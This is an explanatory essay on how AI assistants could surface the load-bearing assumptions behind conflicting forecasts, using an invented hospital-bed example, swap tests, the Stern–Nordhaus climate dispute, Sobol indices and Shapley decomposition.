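# How AI assistants can surface the load-bearing assumptions behind competing forecasts, and how to train them to do it

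## What a user asks when two expert forecasts conflict

An AI assistant is a chat program built on a large language model, a neural network that has learned to continue text and that a developer has then trained to answer requests. A user may give an assistant two forecasts that reach opposite conclusions, both full of figures and written by people with good credentials, and ask which one to believe. People already do something similar on the social network X, where they ask the chatbot Grok to check facts during arguments, as Goldhaber notes in *Epistemics at Scale*. One of Goldhaber's readers doubted that a smarter assistant would bring people to agreement, since people who look for the truth together often fail to agree. Goldhaber replies that many disputes stay open only because nobody has time to work through them, and that software will soon be able to do that work. That may be true,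 but it doesn't settle how the assistant should answer the user.

*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that highly credentialed analysts disagreed about how the cold war was going and what would come next. Tetlock collected checkable predictions from a growing number of experts, waited to see which came true, and found that the specialists barely beat random guessing.

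Researchers can wait to see which forecast proves right, but waiting does little for someone who has to decide now. In April 2020 the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle, forecast around 60,000 deaths from COVID-19 in the first American wave. The forecast reportedly influenced the White House, while epidemiologists criticised it as too optimistic. James, Salomon and colleagues (2021) report in *The Use and Misuse of Mathematical Modeling for Infectious Disease Policymaking* that deaths passed that figure before the end of the month and exceeded 125,000 by July 1. Anyone who asked in mid-April whom to believe needed an answer before those counts were available.

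### The hospital-bed example

A small invented case makes the request easier to handle. A new respiratory virus is about to reach a city of 1,000,000 people with 500 hospital beds free for patients who have it. Two experts forecast whether the city will run out. Both use the same formula:

peak beds needed = population × attack rate × hospitalisation rate × share of patients present at the peak

The attack rate is the share of the population that catches the virus during the wave. The hospitalisation rate is the share of those infected who need a hospital bed at some point. The last factor is needed because patients arrive and leave at different times, so only some of those hospitalised during the wave are in a bed on the busiest day.

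| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Attack rate | 20% | 10% |
| Hospitalisation rate | 1% | 0.8% |
| Share present at the peak | 40% | 35% |
| Peak beds needed | 800 | 280 |
| Beds available | 500 | 500 |
| Conclusion | shortage | no shortage |

Expert A expects 200,000 infections and 2,000 hospital patients, with 800 of them in beds at the peak, which is 300 more than the city can take. Expert B expects 100,000 infections and 800 hospital patients, with 280 in beds at the peak, which would leave 220 beds empty. The arithmetic is correct in both forecasts. The user has no training in epidemiology and has to decide from these two forecasts whether to open a temporary ward.

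Real forecasts of this kind give a spread of possible peaks instead of a single number. In *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, Shea, Borchering and colleagues (2023) asked 16 modelling groups to project a COVID-19 outbreak in a typical American county of 100,000 people with 200 hospital beds. Two of the policies they compared, keeping workplaces closed for six months and reopening them two weeks after the peak, led to similar median peaks. But the chance of running out of beds was 11% if workplaces stayed closed and 34% if they reopened. So two forecasts can have nearly the same median and still differ a good deal on the outcome the user cares about. The invented case omits this spread to keep the sums short.

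### What a forecast model consists of

A forecast model is any way of getting from assumptions to a prediction. It has inputs, such as the 20% and the 1% above, and a structure, which is how the inputs combine. In the hospital-bed example, the structure is multiplication. The model's output is meant to answer a specific question, such as the number of beds in a particular city over a particular period. Two experts can differ in their inputs, their structure, or the question they are answering.

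The two bed forecasts differ only in their inputs, which is the easiest kind of difference to see. Some inputs can be measured. *Disease transmission and control modelling at the science–policy interface* notes that field studies can estimate the household attack rate, the share of a patient's household who catch the disease, and that modellers can use the result directly. Other inputs have little data behind them early on. James and colleagues list how long immunity lasts and how many people will keep to distancing rules among the unknowns of the COVID-19 pandemic, and an expert who needs a value for either has to choose one.

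Differences in model structure are harder to spot because they don't show up in any single number. James and colleagues describe a comparison of four well-established malaria models that researchers fitted to the same setting and ran on the same 16 plans for mass drug treatment. The models ranked the plans in largely the same order but differed enormously on how much malaria a given plan would remove, which a health ministry needs to know to weigh benefits against costs. Similar models can also disagree. *Sensitivity to model structure* compares epidemic models of one basic family and finds that the results differ with even the smallest changes in how a model moves people between groups such as the infected and the recovered. In the hospital-bed example, a third expert might split the city by age, or assume that people cut their contacts as the wards fill up. That expert could accept Expert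 A's hospitalisation rate for the city as a whole and still reach a forecast far from 800.

The experts may also be answering different questions. This happened to professionals in the study by Shea and colleagues, where groups had to report how many days non-essential workplaces would stay closed. For the policy of keeping everything closed throughout, they only had to count days on a calendar, yet their first answers varied widely. Some groups counted from the start of the forecast, others from the first stay-at-home order or the declaration of an emergency, and one group weighted the days by how many businesses had actually shut. After a moderated discussion clarified the question, every group gave the same figure, even though no new evidence about the virus had come in. Experts A and B could differ in the same way if A meant all hospital beds and B meant only intensive care beds.

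Most of the other disagreements in that study remained after the discussion. Projected infections under full reopening still ranged widely, although that policy ranked worst for infections in every model. The groups had also described their models' structures, parameters and assumptions to the organisers, but these descriptions did not immediately explain why the projections differed. In retrospect, Shea and colleagues attributed the differences to several causes, including real scientific dispute about which processes to include, different ways of fitting models to data, random variation, remaining confusion over wording, and assumptions that some groups would by then have revised. Comparing two experts' lists of assumptions is therefore unlikely to settle such a conflict, because the lists show where the experts differ but not which differences matter.

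Many experts never write a model down at all. They have a forecast and a feeling for why. Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, shows one way to get at what lies behind the number. An expert first gives some event U a chance of 10%. The expert then considers a related event O, and says how likely O is and how likely U would be with O and without it. The rules of probability fix what the forecast for U should be:

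P(U) = P(O) × P(U given O) + P(not O) × P(U given not O)

In Molly's example this comes to 13%. The expert's first figure did not match their own beliefs, and nobody could have known that from the figure alone.

Unwritten models also have structures. Molly imagines two forecasters, Arjun and Bernice, predicting how governments would cope with two crises. Arjun applies a single idea of institutional competence to both, so news about one crisis changes his forecast for the other. Bernice judges each crisis separately. They could assign the same probability to each crisis and still disagree about what follows from the two together. Molly calls basic concepts like institutional competence primitives, and suspects that differences in them cause many disagreements that seem to be about numbers.

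### Why past accuracy often fails to decide

A sensible user will ask which expert has been right before. Sometimes that is enough, but often the record supports both. In *How Model Choice Obscures Forecast Uncertainty*, Rametta and Hare (2026) built 120 plausible models of United States Senate elections that gave different weights to factors such as the advantage of sitting senators, each state's partisan lean and the national mood. Of these, 117 predicted the elections from 2010 to 2024 about equally well, but their estimates of the chance of Democratic control in 2026 ranged from 43.2% to 57.6%. Two forecasters who chose models from opposite ends of that range would have named different favourites, and both could have pointed to similarly good records. The models are hard to tell apart by their records because the effect of national conditions shows up mainly in comparisons between election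 years, and the period contains only eight, despite its hundreds of Senate races.

James and colleagues report the same pattern for tuberculosis in South Africa. Eight independent models all matched the target range for new cases in 2012, but in projections to 2025 some showed a steep rise in cases and others showed flat or falling numbers. A planner making a decision about 2025 learns very little from the models' agreement in 2012. The problem is worse for a new virus, because Experts A and B have no earlier wave of it to cite as evidence.

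*When the Best Pandemic Models are the Simplest* argues that officials with several advisers are likely to want to know which assumptions determine a model's behaviour and how the modellers arrived at the values. The user with the two bed forecasts is in the same position and may well want to know the same things, even though they asked "which is right?"

### The replies open to an assistant

An assistant can answer the user in five main ways.

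- A verdict names one expert as right, for instance "believe Expert A and open the ward".
- An average merges the two forecasts into one, which here gives 540 beds.
- A two-sided summary sets out each expert's case and leaves the choice to the user.
- A refusal declines to judge and may send the user to a health authority.
- A conditional answer has the form "if this assumption holds, Expert A is right; if not, Expert B", with probabilities where possible.

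Professionals have an established way to average forecasts. Shea and colleagues averaged every group's probability distribution with equal weight, which produced the 11% and 34% above. A conditional answer instead depends on finding the load-bearing assumptions, which are the ones that would change the forecast's conclusion if replaced by a credible alternative.

### How developers train assistants, and what they lack here

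Which of these replies a user gets depends heavily on training. A language model first learns to predict text from a vast collection of documents. People then write examples of good replies, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. Next, human raters compare replies to the same request and mark the better one, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the assistant writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that made this sequence standard, used about 13,000 prompts for the examples, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning, according to Manning's *Alignment through principles*. Some developers also write down how they want the assistant to behave. Anthropic uses one such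 document, Askell and Carlsmith's *Claude's Constitution*, in training its Claude models.

For some tasks, a developer can replace the raters with a check against a ground truth, meaning a known correct answer. For example, an answer to a mathematics problem can be compared with the known solution, and a program can be run against its tests. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards relies on such checks, and *RubricHub* (2026) notes that the method is hard to apply without a clear ground truth. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls this shortfall in open-ended tasks a "verification gap". Developers increasingly fill it with rubrics, lists of explicit criteria that another language model checks one at a time. The reward is then only as good as that model's judgement, which *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) counts as the drawback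 of the approach.

The question about the two bed forecasts falls into this gap. When the user asks, nobody knows whether the city will run out of beds. A rater comparing two replies can tell which is clearer and whether the arithmetic is correct, but not which expert will be right.

Part of the answer becomes clear with time. ForecastBench scores AI systems as Tetlock once scored experts, on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. It is a project of the Forecasting Research Institute, of which Tetlock is president. On its index, a forecaster who always says 50-50 gets 50 and a perfect one gets 100. Harford reported in October 2026 that the best specialised AI forecasters scored 68.8 and the typical superforecaster, one of a small group of people with an unusually good record, scored 68.9. The two groups answered different questions, but ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty. Scores like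 these can show whether an assistant tends to back the right side over hundreds of questions.

Outcomes show much less about whether a particular reply gave the user good reasons. Suppose the wave peaks at 450 beds, so there is no shortage and Expert B was right. Suppose also that 15% of the city caught the virus, 1% of those people needed a bed, and 30% of the patients were in hospital at the peak, which multiplies out to 450. Then the hospitalisation rate matched Expert A's, the attack rate was halfway between the two experts' estimates, and the share in hospital at the peak was lower than either had assumed. An assistant that had told the user to believe Expert B because only 10% would catch the virus would still get full marks if judged by the outcome.

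## What makes an assumption load-bearing

A conditional answer has to state the assumption it depends on. For the two bed forecasts, that could be the attack rate, the hospitalisation rate or the share of patients present at the peak. The user needs to know which of them to look into before paying for a temporary ward.

### Assumption-Based Planning

The idea of a load-bearing assumption comes from military planning. In 1987 James Dewar and Morlie Levin, researchers at the American policy institute RAND, took on a strategic planning problem for the US Army. Their solution grew into a method that Dewar, in *Assumption-Based Planning*, set out for general use in 2002. It has five steps, which Dewar, in *The essence of Assumption-Based Planning*, illustrates with a plan for a romantic dinner on a restaurant patio:

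1. List the plan's assumptions, such as that the guest is free on Friday and the evening will be warm.
2. Pick out the assumptions that are load-bearing, meaning that the plan's success rests on them, and those that are vulnerable, meaning that future events could overturn them.
3. Choose signposts, which are events that warn of a failing assumption. A morning forecast of rain is one.
4. Take shaping actions, which help an assumption hold. Phoning ahead to reserve a table is one.
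5. Take hedging actions, which prepare for failure. If the car has been acting up, the planner can ask a neighbour today about borrowing theirs.

The assumption that the guest will be available is load-bearing for any dinner of this kind. It is also vulnerable if the dinner is a first date, but fairly safe if it is for a spouse's birthday. Assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable are the most likely to cause nasty surprises.

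*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993), an earlier RAND report, uses the word "important" for what Dewar later called load-bearing. An assumption is important if the plan would have to change significantly were the assumption false. The Army had spent a great deal on preparing to fight alongside other nations' forces, but the assumption that it would do so was not important by this test, because its operations would stay the same if it fought alone. The assumption that its long-range weapons would work was clearly important. The report identifies 23 assumptions behind the Army's draft doctrine, eight of them unstated. Among the examples it prints, only the unstated ones were arguably important, which suggests that an expert's own list may leave out the load-bearing assumptions.

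Almost any assumption will fail eventually, so Dewar and colleagues first set a planning horizon and count an assumption as vulnerable only if a plausible event could make it fail within that horizon. For the two bed forecasts, the horizon is the end of the wave.

Iley and Bil compare the method with engineering procedures for managing risk in *Towards a Proposed Process to Manage Assumptions during the In-Service Phase*. They say it has no explicit step for finding the causes of failure and no regular review once planning ends. The criticism about causes seems overstated, since the second step already involves looking for events that would break each assumption. The criticism about review is fairer, and it matters for forecasts too, because an attack rate that could only be guessed in the first week may be measurable by the fourth.

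### From one plan to two forecasts

Negation works well for testing a statement like "our weapons will be effective" but badly for testing a number, which someone has to replace with a specific alternative. "The attack rate will not be 20%" is almost certainly true, since the real figure could be 19% or 21%, but neither would prevent the shortage Expert A predicts for the city.

The replacement also has to be credible. Expert A multiplies four factors, so setting any one of them low enough removes the shortage. If any replacement were allowed, every assumption in the model would be load-bearing. Requiring credibility makes the definition of load-bearing overlap slightly with Dewar's vulnerability, but the two ideas remain distinct. For example, the hospitalisation rate of a new virus is highly vulnerable, but with 500 beds, whether the city has a shortage doesn't depend on which expert's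 value is right.

An assumption can also be load-bearing for a forecast without explaining why another forecast differs. Both experts accept that the city has 500 free beds. If a new wing brought the total to 850, Expert A's shortage would disappear. If staff sickness cut it to 250, Expert B's 280 patients would no longer fit. Both conclusions therefore depend on the bed count, but it explains none of the 520-bed gap between the two predicted peaks, which would be the same with any number of free beds.

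Shared assumptions are easy to miss because nobody is arguing about them, but if one is wrong, both forecasts can be wrong. For example, two estimates of AI's effect on productivity over ten years use the same formula. The economist Daron Acemoglu multiplied four factors, and Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, replaced the values of three of them after their own reading of the evidence.

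| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks where using AI pays | 23% | 50% |
| Labour cost saved in those tasks | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of costs | 57% | 57% |
| Added productivity growth per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

The 57% appears in both columns, so it explains none of the tenfold gap, although an error in it would throw off both results. Both calculations also leave out the possibility that AI speeds up research itself. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge this and consider their estimate a lower bound in that respect. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) notes that Acemoglu deliberately looked no further than ten years ahead and was sceptical of longer-term forecasts about research productivity. If AI makes invention much faster within the decade, both estimates will probably be too low, and a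 user who had studied only the differences between them would miss this. A revised version of *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) reports that in October 2026 Acemoglu acknowledged that agentic AI (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) had arrived faster than he expected, though he maintained that adoption in production was still slow. This looks like what Dewar calls a signpost.

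When two experts give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them will be right even if an assumption they share is false. If the virus never reaches the city, Expert B's prediction of "no shortage" comes true, but B's estimate of 280 beds was still wrong, and so was the other expert's estimate of 800.

### The swap test

The swap test finds the assumptions that explain the gap between two experts' forecasts. The analyst puts one expert's value for an assumption into the other expert's model, leaves everything else alone, and sees whether the conclusion changes, then does the same in the other direction. The test is a good place to start because at least one qualified person believes each replacement value.

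The bed forecasts have three inputs in dispute, so there are seven possible swaps in each direction. The figures below are peak beds needed.

| Inputs swapped | Expert A's model | Expert B's model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 280 |
| Attack rate | 400 | 560 |
| Hospitalisation rate | 640 | 350 |
| Share present at the peak | 700 | 320 |
| Hospitalisation rate and share | 560 | 400 |
| Attack rate and hospitalisation rate | 320 | 700 |
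| Attack rate and share | 350 | 640 |
| All three | 280 | 800 |

With 500 beds, replacing either expert's attack rate with the other's is enough to reverse that expert's conclusion. Expert A's peak falls to 400 beds, which the city can handle, and Expert B's rises to 560, which it can't. No swap that leaves out the attack rate changes either conclusion. Even with both of the other inputs replaced, Expert A's peak is 560 beds and Expert B's is 400, so the user can ask about the attack rate first.

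The last row of the table checks whether the list of inputs is complete. If two experts differ only in the listed inputs, swapping all of them must turn one forecast into the other. When it doesn't, the experts also differ in something that isn't on the list.

The test uses only the two values the experts hold, and the true value may be neither. If 15% of the city catches the virus, Expert A's model gives 600 beds and Expert B's gives 420, so the experts still disagree about the ward even when they agree about the attack rate. Sensitivity analysis, which measures how much the output changes as an input changes, covers the values in between.

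### When one assumption isn't enough

If the city has 600 free beds and nothing else changes, Expert A still forecasts a shortage and Expert B still doesn't, but the swaps have different effects. Swapping the attack rate alone still flips Expert A's forecast, and now swapping the other two inputs together does too, because the resulting 560 patients fit into 600 beds. Swapping the attack rate alone no longer flips Expert B's forecast, because it also gives 560 patients. Expert B's forecast flips only if the swap also includes either the hospitalisation rate, which brings the need to 700 beds, or the share present at the peak, which brings it to 640.

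A minimal flipping set is a group of assumptions that reverses a model's conclusion when swapped together, and that stops doing so if any member goes back to its old value. With 600 beds each expert has two:

- Expert A flips on the attack rate, or on the hospitalisation rate and the share together.
- Expert B flips on the attack rate and the hospitalisation rate together, or on the attack rate and the share together.

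An assistant that has one of the two lists can work out the other without running the model again. Giving Expert B some of Expert A's values produces the same mixture as giving Expert A the rest of Expert B's values, which is why the same eight numbers appear in both columns of the table. Any group that flips Expert B must therefore include at least one member of every group that flips Expert A.

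So a forecast may depend on a set of assumptions rather than a single one, there may be several such sets, and the sets that would change one expert's forecast may not change the other's. With 600 beds, evidence for the lower attack rate would be enough to persuade Expert A that there will be no shortage, but evidence for the higher rate would not be enough to persuade Expert B that there will be one. An assistant that ran the swaps only on Expert A's model would overstate the importance of the attack rate. It might also make Expert A seem less reliable than Expert B, simply by listing only the ways Expert A could be wrong. *Flag the load bearing premises*, a short guide to arguing about AI safety, warns of this effect and points out that the opposite conclusion will have load-bearing premises too.

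Which assumptions are load-bearing depends on the decision the user has to make with the forecast. Suppose a finance ministry wants to know whether AI will add at least half a percentage point a year to growth. Changing any one of the three disputed inputs to Acemoglu's value lowers Aghion and Bunel's estimate from 0.68 to below that threshold. Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07 reaches the threshold only if all three inputs change to Aghion and Bunel's values, since changing two raises it to 0.46 at most. If the threshold is a tenth of a point instead, changing any one input is enough to push Acemoglu's estimate above it, while Aghion and Bunel's falls below it only if all three change.

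The number of groups to check grows quickly as inputs are added. Dewar and colleagues calculate that a plan with M ways to fail has 2^M − 1 combinations of failures, which is seven for three inputs and 1,048,575 for twenty. They recommend dealing with each failure separately, and looking at a combination only if somebody can clearly show that it needs special attention. That makes sense for planners who have to write a scenario for every case, but on the bed forecasts it would have missed one of Expert A's two flipping sets. A computer can run a million multiplications in moments, but an expert whose model exists only in their head will not answer a million questions, so an assistant has to guess which combinations to ask about.

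### Inputs that move together, and value judgements

In 2006 a British government review led by the economist Nicholas Stern called for deep and immediate cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. Results from DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy, supported modest cuts that grow over time. The review's estimate of the social cost of carbon was $311 a ton, while the best carbon price in DICE was about $17.

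Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, ran what amounts to a swap test on the social discount rate, the yearly rate at which a model reduces the weight of future people's welfare. The rate started at 3% in his DICE model, while Stern's team used 0.1%. Using Stern's rate in DICE raised the carbon price from $17.12 to $159 and the optimal emissions cut for 2015 to 50%. That reverses the conclusion, but it leaves about half of Stern's $311 unexplained, and Nordhaus could not identify the other reasons because the two models were different.

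Then Nordhaus changed a second input. Economic models of this type also need a number for how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With a stable population, the two numbers have to satisfy

return on capital = social discount rate + (that number × growth in consumption per person)

If capital returns 5% a year and consumption grows by 2%, a social discount rate of 3% implies an elasticity of marginal utility of 1, and a rate of zero implies 2.5. This elasticity measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Stern's team combined a rate near zero with an elasticity of 1, which doesn't match the returns investors actually get. When Nordhaus raised the elasticity to 2.25 to restore the match, the carbon price fell back to $19.55.

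So the conclusion depends on the discount rate if the other number is held fixed, but not if the return on capital is. An assistant that reports a swap should say what it held fixed. The inputs to the bed forecasts could be linked in a similar way. If Expert B's hospitalisation rate is lower because doctors send mild cases home, the patients they admit are sicker and will probably stay longer, which would raise the share in hospital at the peak.

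The discount rate is also partly a moral choice. Stern's team argued that the welfare of later generations should count in full, apart from a small allowance for the chance that humanity dies out. Nordhaus chose a rate that fits how people save and what markets pay. Better climate data won't settle which approach is right. The swap test can still identify such an input as load-bearing, but an assistant would be wrong to then give a 60% probability that the discount rate "is" 0.1%, as if the rate were an unknown fact.

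This can happen even with a simple bed count. Suppose Expert B had written 900 beds instead of 500, reasoning that the hospital can postpone planned operations. The hospital would then have room for Expert A's 800 patients, and the apparent dispute about capacity would really be about which patients can wait for their operations.

### Differences with no matching input

Stern later returned to the dispute with Dietz. Their paper, *Endogenous growth, convexity of damages and climate risk* (2014), kept a high discount rate in DICE and changed other assumptions. In the standard version, a year's warming directly reduces only that year's output. They let it also damage capital (machinery and buildings) or productivity, so that the loss carries on into later years. Changing a number in standard DICE could not produce this effect, so they rewrote the equation and ran the model again. The best emissions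 cut for 2015 rose from 15.8% to 21.3% with damage to capital, and to 27.2% with damage to productivity.

They also made damages rise more steeply with temperature. Warming of 4°C reduces world output by 4% in the standard formula and by half in their most severe version. With both changes, the best policy eliminates industrial carbon emissions by 2085, compared with a 37% cut in the standard model. The case for modest cuts therefore had a second flipping set, which left high discounting in place. Nordhaus could not have found it with his swaps, because he changed only discounting and the number tied to it.

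Dietz and Stern's procedure is a good model for handling structural disagreements. An analyst copies the disputed mechanism into the other expert's model, changes as little else as possible, and reruns the model. It is quicker to approximate the mechanism by adjusting an existing input, such as lowering the attack rate to represent people cutting their contacts as the wards fill up, but the lower rate will be wrong as soon as the number of patients changes. Some of the dispute about AI and growth is also structural. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) attributes the range of views partly to different assumptions about whether innovation itself responds to AI.

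### When the experts answer different questions

Swapping assumptions between experts who mean different things by them produces a meaningless number. Stern's review warned of losses of at least 5% of world output each year, "now and forever". Nordhaus points out that the figure is a kind of average over the indefinite future, and that the review's estimate of the loss today appears to be zero. A user who compared the 5% with another economist's estimate of this year's damage would wrongly conclude that the two conflict.

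Single inputs can have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) puts new experimental results into Acemoglu's formula and gets a gain of about 20% over ten years, against Acemoglu's 0.7%. It assumes that using AI is profitable in every exposed task, and it replaces the 27% saving in labour costs with a 175% gain in productivity. But a cost saving can't exceed 100%. A worker who is 2.75 times as productive costs about 64% less per task, and with 64% in the formula the gain is about 7%. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from using two different quantities as the same input, so an assistant should compare definitions and units before it swaps inputs between forecasts.

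### Who decides which alternatives are credible

With 500 beds, Expert A would no longer predict a shortage if the hospitalisation rate were below 0.625%. Neither expert proposes a rate that low, so the swap test doesn't identify the rate as load-bearing. But it would be load-bearing if doctors in another city had measured 0.6%, because that would make 0.6% a credible alternative. Credible alternatives include the experts' own values, but there may be others, especially if both experts learned from the same early cases.

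Published evidence can add alternatives to the list. Standard DICE assumes that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air eventually warms the planet by 3°C. Dietz and Stern also tried 6°C, because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews the science for governments, allowed up to a 10% chance of more than 6°C. They had no evidence on the economic damage from warming above 3°C, so they chose those values by argument. Both kinds of alternative may belong in the analysis, but the assistant should tell the user which are based on evidence and which on argument.

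RAND's planners had to make such judgements about the world 25 to 30 years ahead. They asked 16 experts to imagine waking from a 30-year sleep and to work out what the Army should now look like by asking only ten yes-or-no questions about the new world. The questions people chose showed which changes they took seriously. Dewar and colleagues warn that analysts tend to shift from considering what could happen to predicting what will, and they suggest that outsiders may be better at this step. They also advise against shortening the list early. For example, the Army had long assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe, and planners could easily have dismissed the disappearance of the threat there as too unlikely to consider.

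For that reason, Dewar and colleagues want planners to rule out alternatives only jointly with the organisation's leaders or with their explicit authority. An assistant is in the planners' position and the user is in the leaders'. The user with the two bed forecasts can't judge whether a hospitalisation rate of 0.6% is medically plausible, so the assistant has to find that out from experts and published evidence, and say where it looked. The user should decide how small a chance is small enough to ignore, because a wrong choice could leave the user paying for an empty ward or without beds for patients.

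## Using sensitivity analysis to compare two forecast models

The swap test tries only the values the two experts hold. With a range of credible values for each input, an assistant can use sensitivity analysis to work out how much each input contributes to the uncertainty in a forecast. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes this from uncertainty analysis, which measures how uncertain a forecast is without tracing the causes. For the two bed forecasts, an uncertainty analysis might give a range of 280 to 800 beds needed in the city, and a sensitivity analysis would show how much of that range comes from the attack rate.

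### Changing one input at a time

A very common method is to set every input to a baseline value, then move each one in turn to its lowest and highest credible values while the others stay at baseline. A baseline halfway between the two experts' values has an attack rate of 15%, a hospitalisation rate of 0.9% and 37.5% of patients present at the peak, which gives 506 beds.

| Input changed | Peak beds at Expert B's value | Peak beds at Expert A's value |
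|---|---|---|
| Attack rate | 338 | 675 |
| Hospitalisation rate | 450 | 563 |
| Share present at the peak | 473 | 540 |

The table's ranking of the inputs is sensible, but its range is wrong. Its figures run from 338 to 675 beds, so neither expert's forecast falls inside it. If the city had 700 free beds, every run would show enough beds, even though Expert A forecasts a shortage.

The reason is geometric. Three inputs with a low and a high value each form a cube, and the two experts sit at opposite corners of it. Moving one input at a time from the centre reaches the middle of each face and never a corner. Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, turned this into a general argument against the method. If every input runs from 0 to 1, all the points that the method visits lie inside a ball that just touches the faces of the cube. With k inputs, the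 ball fills this fraction of the cube:

π^(k/2) / (2^k × Γ(k/2 + 1))

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The ball fills 52% of the cube with three inputs but only 0.25% with ten, so Saltelli and colleagues conclude that the method leaves over 99.75% of a ten-input space unexplored. *Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model* (2025) calls even 0.25% a "very generous upper bound", because the method tests only points on a cross of lines inside the ball.

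Unexplored corners matter when two experts disagree about several inputs at once, because the forecasts the user wants to compare lie in those corners. If a model simply adds up its inputs, though, each input has the same effect everywhere and the results in the corners are predictable, which is why Saltelli and colleagues exempt models proved to be linear. Some other corners may be too implausible to explore.

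Modellers have understandable reasons for changing one input at a time. Any change in the output must then come from that input. Changing many inputs together makes a model more likely to crash, though this also exposes errors in it. Saltelli and colleagues add a less respectable reason from the economist Edward Leamer, which is that a full analysis may reveal a range so wide that the client would rather not see it.

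### Sobol indices

Global methods vary all the inputs together. The analyst gives each input a probability distribution, runs the model on many combinations, and measures the spread of the results by their variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Sobol indices, which take their name from the mathematician Ilya Sobol, then attribute that variance to the inputs. For an output Y and an input Xi, the first-order index is

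Si = Var(E[Y | Xi]) / Var(Y)

E[Y | Xi] is the average output when Xi has a particular value and everything else varies. The index is the share of the variance that an analyst could expect to remove by learning the true value of Xi. The total index approaches the input from the other side:

Ti = E[Var(Y | every input except Xi)] / Var(Y)

The total index for an input Xi is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if the analyst knew every input except Xi. When the inputs are independent, the total index exceeds the first-order index by the share of the variance that Xi causes only in combination with other inputs.

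An input can have a first-order index of 0 and a total index of 1. Suppose that Y = X1 × X2, where the two inputs are independent and each averages zero. Learning that X1 is 3 leaves the expected output at 3 × 0 = 0, and so would learning any other value, so the first-order index of X1 is 0. If the two variances are v1 and v2, the variance of Y is v1 × v2. The variance that remains, on average, once the analyst knows X2 but not X1 is also v1 × v2, so the total index of X1 is 1. The same holds for X2. An assistant that computed only first-order indices would report that neither input matters, although all the variation in Y comes from their interaction. The total indices here add up to 2, so they can't be read as shares of the variance.

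For the two bed forecasts, the simplest distribution gives each input an even chance of taking Expert A's value or Expert B's, independently of the other inputs. The eight results of the swap test are then equally likely. The indices can be calculated for the number of beds needed or for whether there is a shortage (1 if there is, 0 if not). For the shortage, the table assumes 600 free beds.

| Input | Beds needed, first-order | Beds needed, total | Shortage, first-order | Shortage, total |
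|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack rate | 86% | 87% | 60% | 80% |
| Hospitalisation rate | 10% | 11% | 7% | 27% |
| Share present at the peak | 3% | 4% | 7% | 27% |

The inputs hardly interact in determining how many beds the city needs, but they interact much more in determining whether it runs out. With 600 beds, the hospitalisation rate affects whether there is a shortage only if the attack rate is high and the share at the peak is low. With 500 beds, the attack rate scores 100% on both indices for a shortage and the other inputs score zero, which agrees with the swap test. So an assistant should compute the indices for the conclusion the user cares about as well as for the number it is based on.

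The indices also depend on the ranges chosen for the inputs. If the hospitalisation rate could be 0.4% or 1.4%, its first-order index for beds needed would rise from 10% to 67%, and the attack rate's index would fall to 24%. Leamer suspected that modellers sometimes "massage" such ranges until the output looks acceptable. Readers need to see the ranges, and where they came from, next to the indices.

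### Dividing the gap between two forecasts

A Sobol index attributes the uncertainty in one model to its inputs. The user with two forecasts may instead want to know where the 520-bed gap between them comes from. Because the bed model multiplies its inputs, logarithms turn the gap into a sum:

ln(800/280) = ln(20/10) + ln(1/0.8) + ln(40/35)

1.050 = 0.693 + 0.223 + 0.134

The attack rate therefore accounts for 66% of the gap, the hospitalisation rate for 21% and the share present at the peak for 13%. The attack rate scored 86% in the table above because variance squares the differences, which exaggerates the largest one.

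Few models divide so neatly. Even with this one, if the user wants the split in beds, it depends on the order of the changes. Changing Expert B's attack rate to Expert A's adds 280 beds if done first and 400 if done last, after the other two inputs have gone up. In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley solved a similar problem, how to share a joint payoff fairly among the players who contributed to it. His solution is to calculate each player's contribution in every possible order and take the average. With three inputs there are six orders.

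| Order of changes | Attack rate adds | Hospitalisation rate adds | Share at peak adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, hospitalisation, share | 280 | 140 | 100 |
| Attack, share, hospitalisation | 280 | 160 | 80 |
| Hospitalisation, attack, share | 350 | 70 | 100 |
| Hospitalisation, share, attack | 400 | 70 | 50 |
| Share, attack, hospitalisation | 320 | 160 | 40 |
| Share, hospitalisation, attack | 400 | 80 | 40 |
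| Average | 338 | 113 | 68 |

The averages come to 65%, 22% and 13% of the gap, close to the logarithmic split. Shapley's method doesn't require the model to have a particular formula, so it also works for models with thresholds or feedback, as long as a computer can run them. It can also show how much each input contributes to a change in the forecast's conclusion. With 600 beds, changing the attack rate moves Expert B's forecast into a shortage in four of the six orders, and each of the other two inputs does so in one, so the shares are 67%, 17% and 17%. With many inputs there are too many orders to try, so analysts average over a random sample of them.

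An input's share of the gap doesn't determine whether it is load-bearing. The share present at the peak explains just 13% of the gap, but if the city had 750 free beds, replacing that input alone would lower Expert A's forecast from 800 to 700 and remove the shortage. The shares also don't show which expert is right. And the method averages over mixtures of the two models that both experts may find incoherent, which matters in the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus.

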